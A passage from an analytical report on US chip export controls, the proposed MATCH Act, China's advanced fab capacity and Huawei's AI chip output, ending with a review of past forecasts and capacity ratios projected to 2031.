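| Servicing at advanced fabs | Banned for American companies | Allowed | Allowed |

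The Dutch licence requirement first applied only to ASML's newer immersion scanners. Since September 2024 it has also covered the older NXT:1970i and 1980i, which ASML still sells to Chinese fabs that make less advanced chips.

The gap between American and foreign toolmakers in what they can service in China may matter more than the gap in what they can sell there. Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA, the largest American toolmakers, can't maintain their machines in China's advanced fabs. ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron still can, including machines they can no longer sell there, according to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*. The United States hasn't substantially updated its export controls since December 2024.

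### What the MATCH Act would do

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026) would ban sales of "chokepoint" equipment to any buyer in China. For particular fabs and companies, the bill would also ban servicing and the sale of almost any equipment.

The bill's original text put all immersion DUV machines on the countrywide list, regardless of accuracy. It also listed three kinds of etching and deposition tools, including those that make the vertical wires in HBM stacks. Lawmakers soon dropped the blanket ban on one of the three, cryogenic etchers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip Commerce of chip export discretion*. In April, allies and American companies got other restrictions removed, but the immersion ban survived, according to Reuters' *US Bill Targeting Chinese Chipmaking Scaled Back Under Pressure*.

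Michael Baumgartner, the Washington state Republican who sponsors the bill in the House, proposed a softer version in June as an amendment to the annual defence bill (Baumgartner, 2026, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*).

| Provision | Original bill | June amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Immersion DUV | Sales refused to all Chinese-owned fabs | Apparently still covered, but with room for exceptions |
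| Companies covered | SMIC, CXMT, YMTC, Huawei, Hua Hong and their affiliates | SMIC, CXMT and YMTC if already under US restrictions; any other Chinese-owned fab making advanced chips |
| Chinese toolmakers | Covered | Covered |
| Servicing | Refused | Requires a licence |
| Deadline for allies | 150 days, plus up to 90 | 240 days, plus up to 60 |
| Expiry | Five years after enactment | Five years after enactment |

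Removing Huawei and Hua Hong from the list of named companies would help them little, because their 7 nm-class lines would still count as fabs making advanced chips. Both versions exempt existing foreign-owned fabs in China, such as SK hynix's memory plant in Wuxi.

American diplomats would have until the deadline to persuade the Netherlands, Japan and other suppliers to adopt equivalent controls. If they fail, the United States would apply its own rules to the foreign machines. Both texts would extend American authority to any machine that has American content or contains a chip designed or made with American technology. This would cover practically every modern scanner. A company that ignored the rules could face fines or lose access to American technology.

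Both versions of the bill would expire after five years, although ChinaTalk describes the bill as making controls almost permanent. A law enacted in December 2026 would lapse in December 2031, at the end of the forecast period.

### Progress in Congress and Dutch opposition

The MATCH Act's prospects have depended on the annual defence bill. In July the Senate's managers planned to include the act and two other chip bills in their version, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (Office of Senator Banks, 2026). The House passed its version that month by 216 votes to 212. Senate Democrats had blocked the Senate's version over the war in Iran, according to *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill* (Lee, 2026).

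In early December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed the chip measures for the first time (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, thought the MATCH Act was too broad and might slip to next year (IO+, *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027*, 2026). But the text of the defence bill released on 8 December included the act, and the House could vote that week (Shepardson and Freifeld, *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*, 2026). The bill would then need the Senate's approval and the president's signature.

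Chris McGuire, whose estimates of Huawei's output appear above, told Reuters that this version was softer than the original. It would still ban the use of American technology in exports of several advanced tools that China can now buy. Its deadlines and servicing rules may differ from those in the June amendment, so the dates below are only a guide.

The Dutch government opposes the bill mainly because it wants to control its own exports. Trade minister Sjoerd Sjoerdsma told parliament that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to" and that ASML might be unable to do any business in China (Quell, 2026, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*). On 9 December Sjoerdsma left for Washington to lobby against the bill. Prime minister Rob Jetten calls it "extremely ill-advised" and unnecessary given existing agreements (ABC News, 2026, *Dutch minister heads to Washington in last-ditch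 bid to halt ban*).

The Netherlands is generally willing to work with Washington on chips. In June, it joined Pax Silica, an American-led alliance on chip and AI supply chains, the same week it lobbied against the bill (Gore-Langton, 2026, *Netherlands joins US chip pact while fighting ASML export curbs*).

### Sales of new machines

A ban on new scanners would hardly affect the number of 7 nm-class wafers China could print. China already has roughly 325 immersion scanners. It needs about 14 of them for its estimated advanced capacity in 2026 and about 49 for the central estimate in 2031.

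Chinese companies would also have time to buy more scanners. At the 2026 rate of about 65 a year, they could import another 43 before a 240-day deadline, or 53 if officials extended it to 300 days. They might well buy faster, as they did in 2024. The June amendment would require officials to report on how they were preventing stockpiling before they could extend the deadline.

Individual companies could still run short of immersion scanners. CXMT would need about 21 to 28 more to grow from 350,000 wafers a month to the 500,000 that SemiAnalysis expects by the end of 2028, if each wafer takes 15 to 20 immersion passes. Other Chinese companies may have enough spare scanners to supply them, but outsiders don't know which machines are idle or who holds them. Unreported transfers between companies make scanner counts for any one fab even less reliable.

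New fabs also need etching, deposition and inspection tools. Inspection is probably the most exposed, because it depends most on imports. If the ban took effect in late August 2027, it would block machines that might otherwise have started processing wafers in volume about a year later, so China would lose little output before late 2028.

### Spare parts and servicing

Servicing restrictions could reduce output much faster, because they affect machines already making chips. ASML and Tokyo Electron keep full-time staff at Chinese fabs to calibrate machines, replace worn parts and prevent breakdowns. ChinaTalk reports that some experts think all the tools would stop working within a year without this help, but gives no failure data to support the estimate.

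ChinaTalk itself doubts that the fabs would halt. Most of the engineers who maintain these machines in China are Chinese, and many work for local subcontractors. If ASML left, the fabs could hire these engineers at higher pay. However, some specialised repairs require staff from the Netherlands or other countries.

Chinese fabs would find parts harder to replace than people. A DUV scanner's laser needs regular replacement, and the main suppliers are Cymer, which ASML owns, and Japan's Gigaphoton. According to ChinaTalk, the bill is too vague to tell whether these suppliers could keep supplying Chinese fabs. The June amendment is somewhat clearer because it lists DUV light sources, lasers and optics among the components that officials must consider restricting. China's own laser maker, Beijing RSLaser, is still several generations behind.

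The American servicing ban offers some evidence against a complete collapse within a year. American toolmakers have been unable to maintain their machines in China's advanced fabs since October 2022, yet SMIC has since introduced N+2 and N+3 and was running at 97 percent of its total capacity in the third quarter of 2026. Its American tools must have kept working, or SMIC must have replaced them. However, the ban didn't apply to ASML's scanners, which are harder to maintain and have no good Chinese substitute.

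China's large scanner fleet is also a source of spare parts. Engineers could take many machines apart to keep the rest running, although fabs making memory and older chips would lose capacity. Worn lasers and lenses would eventually become a problem for every machine.

The outcome depends heavily on how fast scanners fail. In a scenario where servicing stops in late 2027 and China has 325 immersion scanners, losing 20 percent of the remaining scanners each year would leave about 133 after four years, more than twice the 49 that advanced fabs would need. Losing half each year would leave only 20. Even if they did nothing else, those 20 could print only about 65,000 7 nm-class wafers a month, less than half the central estimate for 2031.

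Losses closer to 20 percent seem more likely, given the supply of engineers and spare machines. But yields on N+3 and especially N+4 could fall before any scanner stops completely, because a poorly calibrated machine prints patterns slightly out of line and quadruple patterning leaves very little room for error.

### Components for Chinese toolmakers

Both texts treat Chinese toolmakers the same way as advanced fabs, so foreign companies couldn't freely sell them parts. Besides optics and lasers, the June amendment mentions electrostatic chucks, which hold a wafer flat with an electric charge, and the radio-frequency generators that power etching machines.

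Aishengna's experience suggests that such limits could work. Late deliveries of Japanese parts held back its scanner production in 2026, and without those parts it probably couldn't make the 20 machines it plans for 2027. The immediate effect on advanced chips would be small, because fabs will probably use these scanners for 28 nm chips first.

A shortage of parts for etching and deposition machines could do more harm. Chinese toolmakers already win more than 40 percent of domestic orders for these machines, and fabs would rely on those toolmakers even more if foreign sales stopped. When the harm would begin depends on how many parts the toolmakers have stockpiled, which they don't disclose. After the parts ran out, fabs would still have the machines already delivered, so the main effect would be slower growth, probably from 2028 or 2029.

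### Memory tools

Restrictions on memory tools could affect AI chips more than restrictions on SMIC would, because HBM is likely to limit Huawei's output until about 2029. The original bill named CXMT and covered the tools that etch and fill the vertical holes in HBM dies. The June amendment doesn't name these tools, so its countrywide controls would cover them only if they fell under an existing control category or officials added them. But its separate controls on particular fabs would apply to almost any equipment, so they would cover these tools at CXMT's fabs if those fabs make advanced chips or are already under American restrictions.

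SemiAnalysis expects CXMT's HBM capacity to grow from 55,000 wafers a month at the end of 2027 to 100,000 at the end of 2028. In the extreme case that a ban froze capacity at 55,000, the chips completed in 2028 would use about 634,000 HBM wafers instead of 726,000, given the five-month production delay. That is a drop of only 13 percent. In 2029 the drop would be more than 40 percent, even if CXMT would otherwise have stopped growing at 100,000.

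CXMT could offset the loss by raising its overall HBM yield from about 25 percent to about 45 percent. At that yield, 55,000 wafers a month would match the output of 100,000 at the current yield. It could also move equipment from ordinary memory to HBM or buy Chinese etching machines. A real ban would therefore probably have a smaller effect than this calculation suggests.

### Whether tighter rules would cap China's capacity

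Supporters of tighter controls argue that China can't make advanced chips without American and allied equipment, so closing the gaps between American, Dutch and Japanese export rules would preserve their lead. In an endorsement published in *Baumgartner Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Tighten Controls on Sensitive Chipmaking Equipment* (Office of Congressman Michael Baumgartner, 2026), McGuire notes that chipmaking equipment is the Netherlands' largest export to China and Japan's second largest. The lobbying group FDD Action (2026) adds that American toolmakers lose business to Dutch and Japanese rivals under the current rules.

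The EUV ban is good evidence that denying China a machine can work when only one company makes it, since China still has no 5 nm-class production. It is weaker evidence that a ban on immersion DUV scanners would work, because China has already bought hundreds of them. A ban on new scanners alone wouldn't cap China's production of 7 nm-class chips by 2031, but it might if combined with strict limits on servicing and components.

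Critics reply that tighter controls would push Chinese fabs to buy Chinese tools, which would help Chinese toolmakers improve their products. Domestic toolmakers' share of Chinese orders rose from about 10 percent to 35 percent in the three years after the October 2022 controls. But Beijing was also subsidising toolmakers and pressing fabs to buy from them, so it's hard to tell how much of the increase the controls caused.

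ChinaTalk argues that the risk is greatest in etching and deposition, where Chinese machines are already close to what advanced fabs need. It also argues that losing ASML's lithography machines could stop China's advanced chipmaking for some years. Both texts recommend that officials look for equipment that China doesn't yet make in volume at a comparable standard. Banning that equipment would mainly restrict the tools that China is slowest to replace.

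A ban would still help Chinese scanner makers in the longer term, because fabs that would rather buy from ASML would have to help them find and fix defects. Since Chinese scanners are unlikely to make many 7 nm-class chips before 2031, tighter controls could reduce China's output during the forecast period but leave it with a stronger tool industry afterwards.

China could retaliate. In July it condemned the plan to add the chip measures to the defence bill as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). ChinaTalk mentions limits on rare earths, a group of metals used in powerful magnets and other precise components, as a possible response. A severe shortage could slow toolmakers and also reduce the growth of TSMC, Samsung and Intel. ChinaTalk suggests that Beijing might respond less strongly to a law passed by Congress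 than to a decision by the president, but acknowledges that Beijing might not care about the difference.

The cost to ASML would be significant but manageable. Morningstar estimates that the bill threatens €5 billion to €7 billion of ASML's sales in China, or 15 to 21 percent of its total 2025 sales, but thinks the company could sell most of those machines elsewhere. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) puts the figure at up to $9 billion. Dutch members of parliament argue that Washington could undermine the technological advantage it wants to protect, according to The Hague Insider's *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act* (2026). ASML's order book is full for now, so losing Chinese sales is unlikely to slow its research much.

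Allied resistance could weaken the MATCH Act more than any of these costs. In 1982 the Reagan administration ordered European subsidiaries of American companies to stop work on a Soviet gas pipeline. European governments told the companies to continue, and Washington withdrew the order within months. According to ChinaTalk, the MATCH Act is less likely to end this way, because the countries have been negotiating for years and the Netherlands and Japan already accept some American authority over chip exports. But ChinaTalk expects the administration to enforce only the minimum on parts suppliers, which would leave some of the most important spare parts available.

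### What looser rules would add

Controls could also weaken. The Trump administration has considered reversing some of them and has allowed disputes over AI chip sales to drag on. If Congress doesn't pass the MATCH Act, the president could relax American limits on tools without new legislation, although sales of ASML's machines would still depend on the Dutch government.

Letting SMIC's advanced fabs buy more NXT:1980i scanners would add little, because China has a surplus of them. Newer models would be more useful for N+4. Each newer scanner could support about 1,900 wafers a month at the 5 nm class, so 20 of them could support about 37,000. But SMIC probably won't have N+4 ready before 2028, so most of the benefit would come in 2029 or later.

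American inspection and etching tools, along with their makers' engineers, could help SMIC sooner by improving its yields. A wafer provides enough working dies for 25 Ascend 950s at the higher of the two published defect densities and 41 at the lower. If better tools moved SMIC from the higher density to the lower, it could make 64 percent more working dies from the same number of wafers. No source shows how much of that improvement depends on American equipment. Huawei would also need enough memory to use the extra dies.

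Renewed sales of HBM would raise Huawei's output fastest, because Huawei could put foreign stacks straight into packages. Ten million 36 GB stacks would be enough for 1.25 million Ascend 960s, or about 1 million after a fifth of the packages failed. This equals all the compute that Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce in 2028 using Chinese HBM. The memory makers are already short of capacity, so they would have to divert the stacks from other customers.

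Allowing EUV sales to China would make the largest difference in the long run, but even if they were allowed immediately, they would make little difference by 2031. ASML can't meet existing demand in 2027 or 2028, and SMIC would have to develop a new process for the machines before it could use them in volume.

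## How earlier projections turned out

Forecasters have underestimated Huawei's yearly AI chip output by factors of four and five, but SMIC's reported wafer target for 2025 may have been two and a half times too high. Total AI compute grew faster than expected, although Intel and Samsung fell behind their own schedules.

The later figures used to judge these forecasts are also estimates. Epoch AI's figure of 800,000 Ascend chips for 2025 relies heavily on SemiAnalysis's count, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation.

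### The 2023 forecasting questions

Grunewald and Phenicie wrote their December 2023 paper for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) as a guide for forecasters. They posted about 20 questions on the forecasting website Metaculus, each meant to capture one part of China's ability to make AI chips, but didn't predict China's chip output themselves.

One question was whether a Chinese company would market an immersion scanner by 2025. The first reports that a company had begun making them came in July 2026. Another was whether a Chinese fab would have a process with more than 150 million transistors per square millimetre by 2027. SMIC's N+3 has 113 million, and N+4 probably won't arrive before 2028, so the answer looks like no. But by Huawei's own count, which Epoch AI reports, its phone chips had 155 million in 2025 and 238 million in 2026, when it began stacking dies. A forecaster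 who understood SMIC's technology well could still get this question wrong, because the answer depends on how the transistors are counted.

Predictions about SMIC's next process were too optimistic. TrendForce's *SMIC Reported to Complete 5nm Chips by 2025* (2025) relayed claims that SMIC would finish developing a 5 nm process that year and that Huawei would use it for the Ascend 910C. Huawei kept the 910C on 7 nm, and SMIC's N+3 process turned out to be 7 nm class too.

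### SMIC's target of 50,000 wafers

In March 2025, CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* cited anonymous industry sources who said SMIC expected to go from 20,000 to 50,000 wafers a month at 7 nm by the end of the year. According to these sources, SMIC had enough immersion scanners for 85,000 wafers a month at its two most advanced Shanghai fabs, but was short of American tools for etching, deposition and inspection. Two other Chinese companies and Huawei's Dongguan fab had bought such tools, supposedly for older chips, and SMIC obtained them by early 2025.

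Other analysts made similar forecasts. China Daily (2025) reported in July that the investment bank Jefferies thought SMIC's production would reach nearly 50,000 wafers a month that year, and SemiAnalysis forecast capacity of 45,000 by December. But in February 2026 Nikkei Asia's sources put the output of all Chinese fabs at fewer than 20,000 wafers a month. That is no more than SMIC alone was supposedly making before it got the extra tools. Shilov, in *China to increase leading-edge chip output by 5x in two years*, infers from UBS's broader estimate that the output of SMIC's 7 nm lines is well below 30,000 to 50,000 wafers a month.

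SMIC may have come within about 10 percent of its target if the target was for installed capacity, but it reached less than half if the target was for output. A slow ramp could explain part of the difference, since some of the tools were still uninstalled in March.

CSIS also predicted that Huawei would have millions of Ascend chips within a year or two. That was right, since Epoch AI's estimates for 2025 and 2026 add up to 2.3 million. But many of those chips contained foreign parts, so the total is weak evidence that SMIC met its target.

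### Huawei's output in 2025

According to McGuire, the US Commerce Department said in June 2025 that China would make 200,000 AI chips that year. Epoch AI later estimated four times that number for Huawei alone. Patel and colleagues called the 200,000 figure "significantly off the mark" and put Huawei's output at 805,000.

Neither McGuire nor Epoch AI explains how the department reached its number. In the methodology for its chip sales data, Epoch AI suggests that the number may have covered only chips made entirely within China. Even by that definition, 200,000 looks too high. CXMT could process 5,000 HBM wafers a month by the end of 2025. At the yields Epoch AI assumes for 2026, a full year at that rate would have supplied memory for only about 120,000 Ascend 910Cs. The department might have been closer if it meant chips with Chinese processor dies and memory from anywhere.

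Most other forecasts for 2025 were also low. MERICS's *Despite Huawei’s progress, Nvidia continues to dominate AI chips market in China* put Huawei's plan at 300,000 Ascend 910Bs and 100,000 910Cs. The investment bank Mizuho came much closer. In May 2025, its analyst Vijay Rakesh predicted that Huawei would ship 700,000 Ascends, with a yield of about 30 percent on the 910C, according to TechNode's *Huawei to ship 700,000 Ascend AI chips in 2025 despite yield challenges* (2025).

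### Dies from TSMC and memory from Korea

Huawei's unit counts are a poor guide to SMIC's output because Huawei also has a stock of dies made by TSMC. CSIS's government sources put that stock at more than 2 million dies, while SemiAnalysis estimated about 3 million.

The stock of dies may have been large enough for every Ascend that Huawei made in 2024 and 2025. An Ascend 910B contains one of these dies and a 910C contains two. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei made about 400,000 910Bs and 50,000 910Cs in 2024, and 200,000 910Bs and 600,000 910Cs in 2025, which together contain about 1.9 million dies. CSIS's sources said that roughly a quarter of 910Cs failed in packaging. If all Ascends failed at that rate, Huawei used about 2.5 million dies.

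SMIC was also making Ascend dies, but nobody outside the companies knows how many, as McGuire acknowledged in ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*. Morgan Stanley expected SMIC to process 7,000 wafers a month in 2025, mainly for Ascends, with a 30 percent yield by year-end, according to Wccftech's *Morgan Stanley Guts SMIC’s Huawei AI GPU Revenue By More Than 50%*. At about 80 dies per wafer, that would be 2 million good dies a year, more than Huawei's 2025 chips contained. Some of SMIC's dies could therefore have been waiting for memory while Huawei shipped chips containing TSMC dies.

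Foreign memory made Huawei's 2026 chip output hard to forecast. In September 2025, Patel and colleagues predicted that output would fall to about 300,000 chips in 2026, because Huawei's foreign HBM would run out and CXMT could make only enough for 250,000 to 300,000. Epoch AI now expects 1.5 million, five times as many. The forecast for Chinese HBM has held up fairly well, since Epoch AI expects there to be enough for 240,000 chips. The forecast for total output was too low because Huawei still had foreign HBM left, smuggled more, and designed the Ascend 950PR to use slower memory.

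Huawei's reported plans for 2026 were also too low. RCR Wireless' *Huawei to double output of Ascend AI chips* cites a Bloomberg report that Huawei planned to make 600,000 910Cs and up to 1.6 million dies across all its models. Epoch AI expects 1.5 million chips, which would need about 3 million dies.

### The Council on Foreign Relations projection

McGuire published the Council on Foreign Relations projection in December 2025, after the Trump administration announced that it would let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to China. McGuire opposed the decision and argued that Huawei was too far behind to justify it. To make this argument harder to dismiss, the projection included a high case that favoured Huawei.

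In the high case, all of Huawei's 2025 chips were 910Cs, its 2026 chips were half 910Cs and half 950s, and its 2027 chips were all 950s. The median case had the same mix but half as many chips. McGuire assumed that Nvidia's unit output would grow by 50 percent a year, and that each new Nvidia chip would make up 20 percent of production in its first year and 80 percent in its second.

| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
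|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei chips, high case | 800,000 | 2 million | 4 million |
| Share of Nvidia's compute, high case | 5% | 4% | 2% |
| Huawei chips, median case | 400,000 | 1 million | 2 million |
| Share of Nvidia's compute, median case | not stated | under 3% | 1% |
| Nvidia chips | 4.5 million | 6.75 million | 10.1 million |
| Epoch AI's later estimate, Huawei chips | 800,000 | 1.5 million | – |
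| Epoch AI's later estimate, Nvidia chips | 4.5 million | 5.9 million | – |
| Huawei's share of Nvidia's compute, from Epoch AI's figures | about 5–9% | just under 4% | – |

McGuire described 800,000 Huawei chips in 2025 as double the highest public estimate, but SemiAnalysis had published a slightly higher figure three months earlier. The 800,000 figure is now the standard estimate, although about a quarter of the chips were 910Bs, which are slower than the 910Cs McGuire assumed. Epoch AI puts Huawei's compute that year at 530,000 H100-equivalents and sales by the main chip designers at over 10 million. Huawei's compute was therefore between 5 and 9 percent of Nvidia's, depending on how much of that total was Nvidia's.

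Huawei's expected chip count for 2026 is halfway between McGuire's two cases, but its compute as a share of Nvidia's almost matches the high case. That is because the high case overestimated both companies' compute, and the two errors partly cancelled out. By Epoch AI's chip performance ratings, the high case would give Huawei about 1.3 million H100-equivalents, nearly 50 percent more than the 880,000 it now expects. McGuire also assumed 14 percent more Nvidia chips than Epoch AI does, and may have rated each one more highly.

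The high case for 2027 looks hard to reach with Chinese HBM alone. If memory yields stayed at the level Epoch AI assumes for 2026, Huawei's share of Chinese HBM would supply about 800,000 Ascend 950s. The other 3.2 million would need smuggled or slower memory. The memory shortage would hardly change McGuire's conclusion, since even a hundredfold increase in Huawei's production by 2027 would leave Huawei with less than half of Nvidia's compute.

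### The AI 2027 compute forecast

In *Compute Forecast*, Dean (2025) estimated the computing power behind *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's scenario of how AI might develop over the following few years. Dean expected compute per unit of chip area to grow by a factor of 1.35 a year and the total area of AI chips by 1.65, with packaging and HBM as the main limits. Together, these would increase the world's stock of AI compute by a factor of about 2.25 a year.

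Dean forecast production of 11 million H100-equivalents in 2025, 25 million in 2026 and 60 million in 2027. The 2025 forecast was very close to Epoch AI's estimate of over 10 million. The 2026 forecast is too low, since Nvidia alone should ship 23 million that year and the earlier estimate for all US-aligned designers was 34 million to 44 million.

Faster chips explain some of the error. Dean expected the average AI chip in 2026 to provide 1.64 times as much compute per unit of area as an H100. Nvidia's chips provide about 1.9 times as much, assuming each has two dies of roughly the H100's size. The industry must also have made more chips than Dean expected.

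Epoch AI's *Estimating the costs of AI chip production* finds that total AI compute has grown by a factor of about 3.3 a year since 2022. A forecast that used Dean's 2.25 instead would be too low by a factor of about three after three years.

Dean also thought a wafer shortage was very unlikely to limit AI chip production before 2028. By June 2026, TSMC couldn't make enough 3 nm wafers for its AI customers.

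The forecast is harder to test for China because Dean didn't give a separate figure for Chinese chip production. The forecast put China's share of the world's AI compute at about 12 percent, including imported and smuggled chips. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* compares the AI Futures Project's figure of 11 percent for 2026 with an Epoch AI estimate of 11.5 percent. But Epoch's estimate is a share of electrical power, which probably overstates China's share of compute because its chips are less efficient. Even an accurate share of compute would be a poor measure of SMIC's production, since much of this compute comes from Nvidia chips.

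### Delays at Intel and Samsung

In a 2014 forum discussion about ASML, Intel was projected to introduce EUV in 2016, three years before any company used it in commercial production. Grunewald and Phenicie date volume production of 7 nm-class chips to 2018 at TSMC, 2019 at Samsung and 2021 at Intel. Intel had originally planned its comparable process, which it called 10 nm, for about 2016. It blamed much of the delay on multipatterning, the technique SMIC now depends on.

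New fabs have also fallen behind schedule. When Intel announced its Ohio site in 2022, it planned to start production in 2025, but the date is now 2030 or 2031. Samsung planned to open its fab in Taylor, Texas, in 2024 but still hadn't finished it in July 2025.

Intel missed its 2024 sales target of $500 million for its Gaudi AI chips, then set a goal of 200,000 to 250,000 Gaudi 3 chips for 2025, worth about $3 billion. It has apparently not published Gaudi revenue since, according to Epoch AI, and it wrote off $361 million of related inventory in 2025.

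These failures had little effect on total AI compute because Nvidia and TSMC grew so quickly. Nvidia's data-centre revenue rose from $15 billion in the year to January 2023 to $115 billion two years later. Adding up every company's announced plans would have overestimated Intel and Samsung, while extending TSMC's past growth would have greatly underestimated the AI boom.

### Which forecasts did best

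| Forecast | Predicted | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|
| SMIC's aim, reported by CSIS, end of 2025 | 50,000 wafers a month | Capacity of 45,000, or output under 20,000 |
| Commerce Department, 2025 | 200,000 Chinese AI chips | 800,000 from Huawei alone |
| Patel and colleagues, 2026 | About 300,000 Ascends | 1.5 million |
| McGuire's high case, 2026 | 4% of Nvidia's compute | Just under 4% |
| Dean, 2025 | 11 million H100-equivalents | Over 10 million |
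| Dean, 2026 | 25 million H100-equivalents | 34–44 million |

The best forecasts covered total compute or Huawei's share of it, and extended no more than about a year ahead. They combined several inputs, so an error in one could offset an error in another. Targets set by companies on both sides of the gap were much less reliable. Patel and colleagues' forecast for 2026 shows the danger of relying on a single bottleneck, because their HBM estimate was good but Huawei found other memory.

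Forecasters tended to overestimate China's wafer output and the pace of its new processes, but underestimated how many AI chips Huawei could assemble. They also underestimated total compute on the US-aligned side, while expecting too much from Intel and Samsung. As Huawei's foreign stockpiles run out, its chip count should follow Chinese manufacturing more closely, which would remove one reason forecasts of that count were too low.

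Broad judgements have also changed. After SMIC's 7 nm phone chip appeared, Patel, Ahmad and Xie (2023) wrote in *China AI & Semiconductors Rise* that it was "abundantly clear that the export controls are failing". Two years later, their firm concluded that the controls had effectively limited China's chip production.

This record suggests that the earlier range for China's capacity at the end of 2031, 120,000 to 180,000 wafers a month, is too narrow. Less than a year after CSIS reported SMIC's target, estimates of SMIC's wafers differed by more than a factor of two, though part of the difference may have come from confusing capacity with output. A factor of two either side of the central estimate of 155,000 would give roughly 80,000 to 310,000.

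## The capacity ratio to 2031 and the assumptions that move it most

TSMC, Samsung and Intel will probably have about ten times China's advanced chip capacity at the end of 2031, down from about 16 times at the end of 2026. The 2031 estimate is very uncertain. The ratio would be under three if China met its official targets on time, and more than 40 if China started from the lowest current estimate and then lost access to foreign tools and servicing.

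These ratios are this report's own arithmetic, built from the capacity estimates in the earlier sections.

### Three paths for China

All three paths use the same US-aligned capacity, the extrapolated total at the 7 nm class and better, which grows by about 10 percent a year. The Chinese paths differ as follows:

- Low: China has 25,000 wafers a month at the end of 2026 and grows to 45,000 by the end of 2028, using machines that arrive before a ban on new tools and servicing takes full effect. It then loses an assumed 10 percent of its capacity each year as machines wear out.
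- Middle: China follows SemiAnalysis's forecast for SMIC of 60,000 wafers a month in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027, then keeps adding 20,000 a year.
- High: China starts at 65,000, reaches its target of 100,000 by the end of 2027 and adds another 500,000 by the end of 2030. It has no reported target for 2031, so capacity stays at 600,000.

| End of year | US-aligned | China, low | China, middle | China, high | Ratio, low | Ratio, middle | Ratio, high |
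|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 960,000 | 25,000 | 60,000 | 65,000 | 38 | 16 | 15 |
| 2027 | 1,060,000 | 35,000 | 80,000 | 100,000 | 30 | 13 | 11 |
| 2028 | 1,170,000 | 45,000 | 100,000 | 180,000 | 26 | 12 | 6.5 |
| 2029 | 1,290,000 | 41,000 | 120,000 | 330,000 | 31 | 11 | 3.9 |
| 2030 | 1,420,000 | 36,000 | 140,000 | 600,000 | 39 | 10 | 2.4 |
| 2031 | 1,560,000 | 33,000 | 160,000 | 600,000 | 47 | 9.8 | 2.6 |

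*Installed capacity at the 7 nm class and better, in wafers per month. Each ratio is US-aligned capacity divided by Chinese capacity on that path.*

The middle ratio for 2026 is lower than the 21 to 1 given earlier because it uses SemiAnalysis's figure, which is higher than the central estimate of 45,000 wafers a month. The choice of estimate hardly matters by 2031, when the central estimate reaches 155,000 and the middle path 160,000. The difference between capacity and output matters more. If China now processes only about 20,000 wafers a month and the US-aligned fabs are full, the current output ratio is 48 to 1.

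The absolute gap in capacity can widen even as the ratio falls. On the middle path, China adds 100,000 wafers a month of capacity over five years while the US-aligned producers add 600,000, so the gap grows from 900,000 to 1.4 million.

Most of the uncertainty comes from the Chinese side. The middle ratio in 2031 would be 6.9 if the US-aligned producers completed only their committed expansions, and about 14 if all of ASML's new EUV machines went to processors rather than memory. That is a twofold range, whereas the low and high Chinese paths differ by a factor of 18.

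Both the low and high paths are unlikely. The record of past forecasts suggested a range of 80,000 to 310,000 wafers a month for China in 2031, which would put the ratio between 5 and 20.

### Adjusting for density and yield

A wafer made on a denser process holds more transistors, so counting wafers alone understates the US-aligned lead. TSMC's N3P process fits about 224 million transistors per square millimetre, compared with 138 million for N5 and 108 million for N6. Ahmad and Wagner give 460 million for an AMD chip that stacks a 2 nm die on an N3P die. Subtracting the N3P figure leaves about 236 million for the 2 nm layer.

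The average of these densities, weighted by each node's capacity, is about 163 million in 2026, using a guess of 160 million for Samsung's and Intel's newer lines. SMIC's N+3 has 113 million, so the average US-aligned wafer holds about 1.4 times as many transistors as an N+3 wafer. This ratio slightly understates the gap, because some of China's wafers still use N+2, at about 93 million.

By 2031 the US-aligned average could reach about 204 million if most new capacity is at 2 nm or better. China's average would be about 126 million if half its wafers used N+4. China's disadvantage per wafer would therefore grow slightly, to a factor of 1.6.

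The yield gap should narrow in China's favour, since SMIC has more room to improve than TSMC. The calculation below uses 400 mm² dies, as in the earlier examples. It assumes that SMIC's defects fall steadily from 0.26 per square centimetre in 2026 to 0.14 in 2031, while the US-aligned producers stay at 0.07. SMIC's yield would then rise from 35 to 57 percent, while the US-aligned producers' yield would stay at 76 percent.

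| End of year | Wafers | Wafers adjusted for density | Working 400 mm² dies | Wafers at the 5 nm class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 16 | 23 | 34 | No Chinese capacity |
| 2027 | 13 | 20 | 26 | No Chinese capacity |
| 2028 | 12 | 19 | 21 | No Chinese capacity |
| 2029 | 11 | 17 | 17 | 89 |
| 2030 | 10 | 16 | 15 | 29 |
| 2031 | 9.8 | 16 | 13 | 17 |

*US-aligned lead over China on the middle path. The density and yield columns each make one adjustment.*

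With both adjustments, the lead falls from about 49:1 in 2026 to 21:1 in 2031. The ratio compares the number of transistors on working dies, which is closer than a wafer count to what a chip designer can use.

The yield adjustment depends heavily on die size. In 2026 the US-aligned lead is about 21 to 1 in working phone processors but 73 to 1 in working 800 mm² dies, the size of very large AI processors, even though both ratios are based on the same wafers.

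Goldman Sachs is more pessimistic about SMIC's current yield but gives a similar figure for 2030. It expects yields of 23 percent in 2026, 50 percent in 2030 and 75 percent in 2035, according to Financial News' *China's 10-Year Semiconductor Self-Reliance Battle* (2026). If the 23 percent applies to 400 mm² dies, the lead in working dies in 2026 is 53 to 1 instead of 34 to 1. With the bank's 2030 figure, that year's ratio stays at 15 to 1.

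SMIC could also increase its transistor density more than the table assumes. Ahmad and Wagner sketch a possible N+5 process with 164 million transistors per square millimetre, which would move power wiring to the back of the wafer. If China's wafers in 2031 were half N+4 and half N+5, the density-adjusted ratio would be 13 instead of 16. But N+4 probably won't arrive before 2028, and N+5 would add several difficult manufacturing steps.

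### The 5 nm threshold

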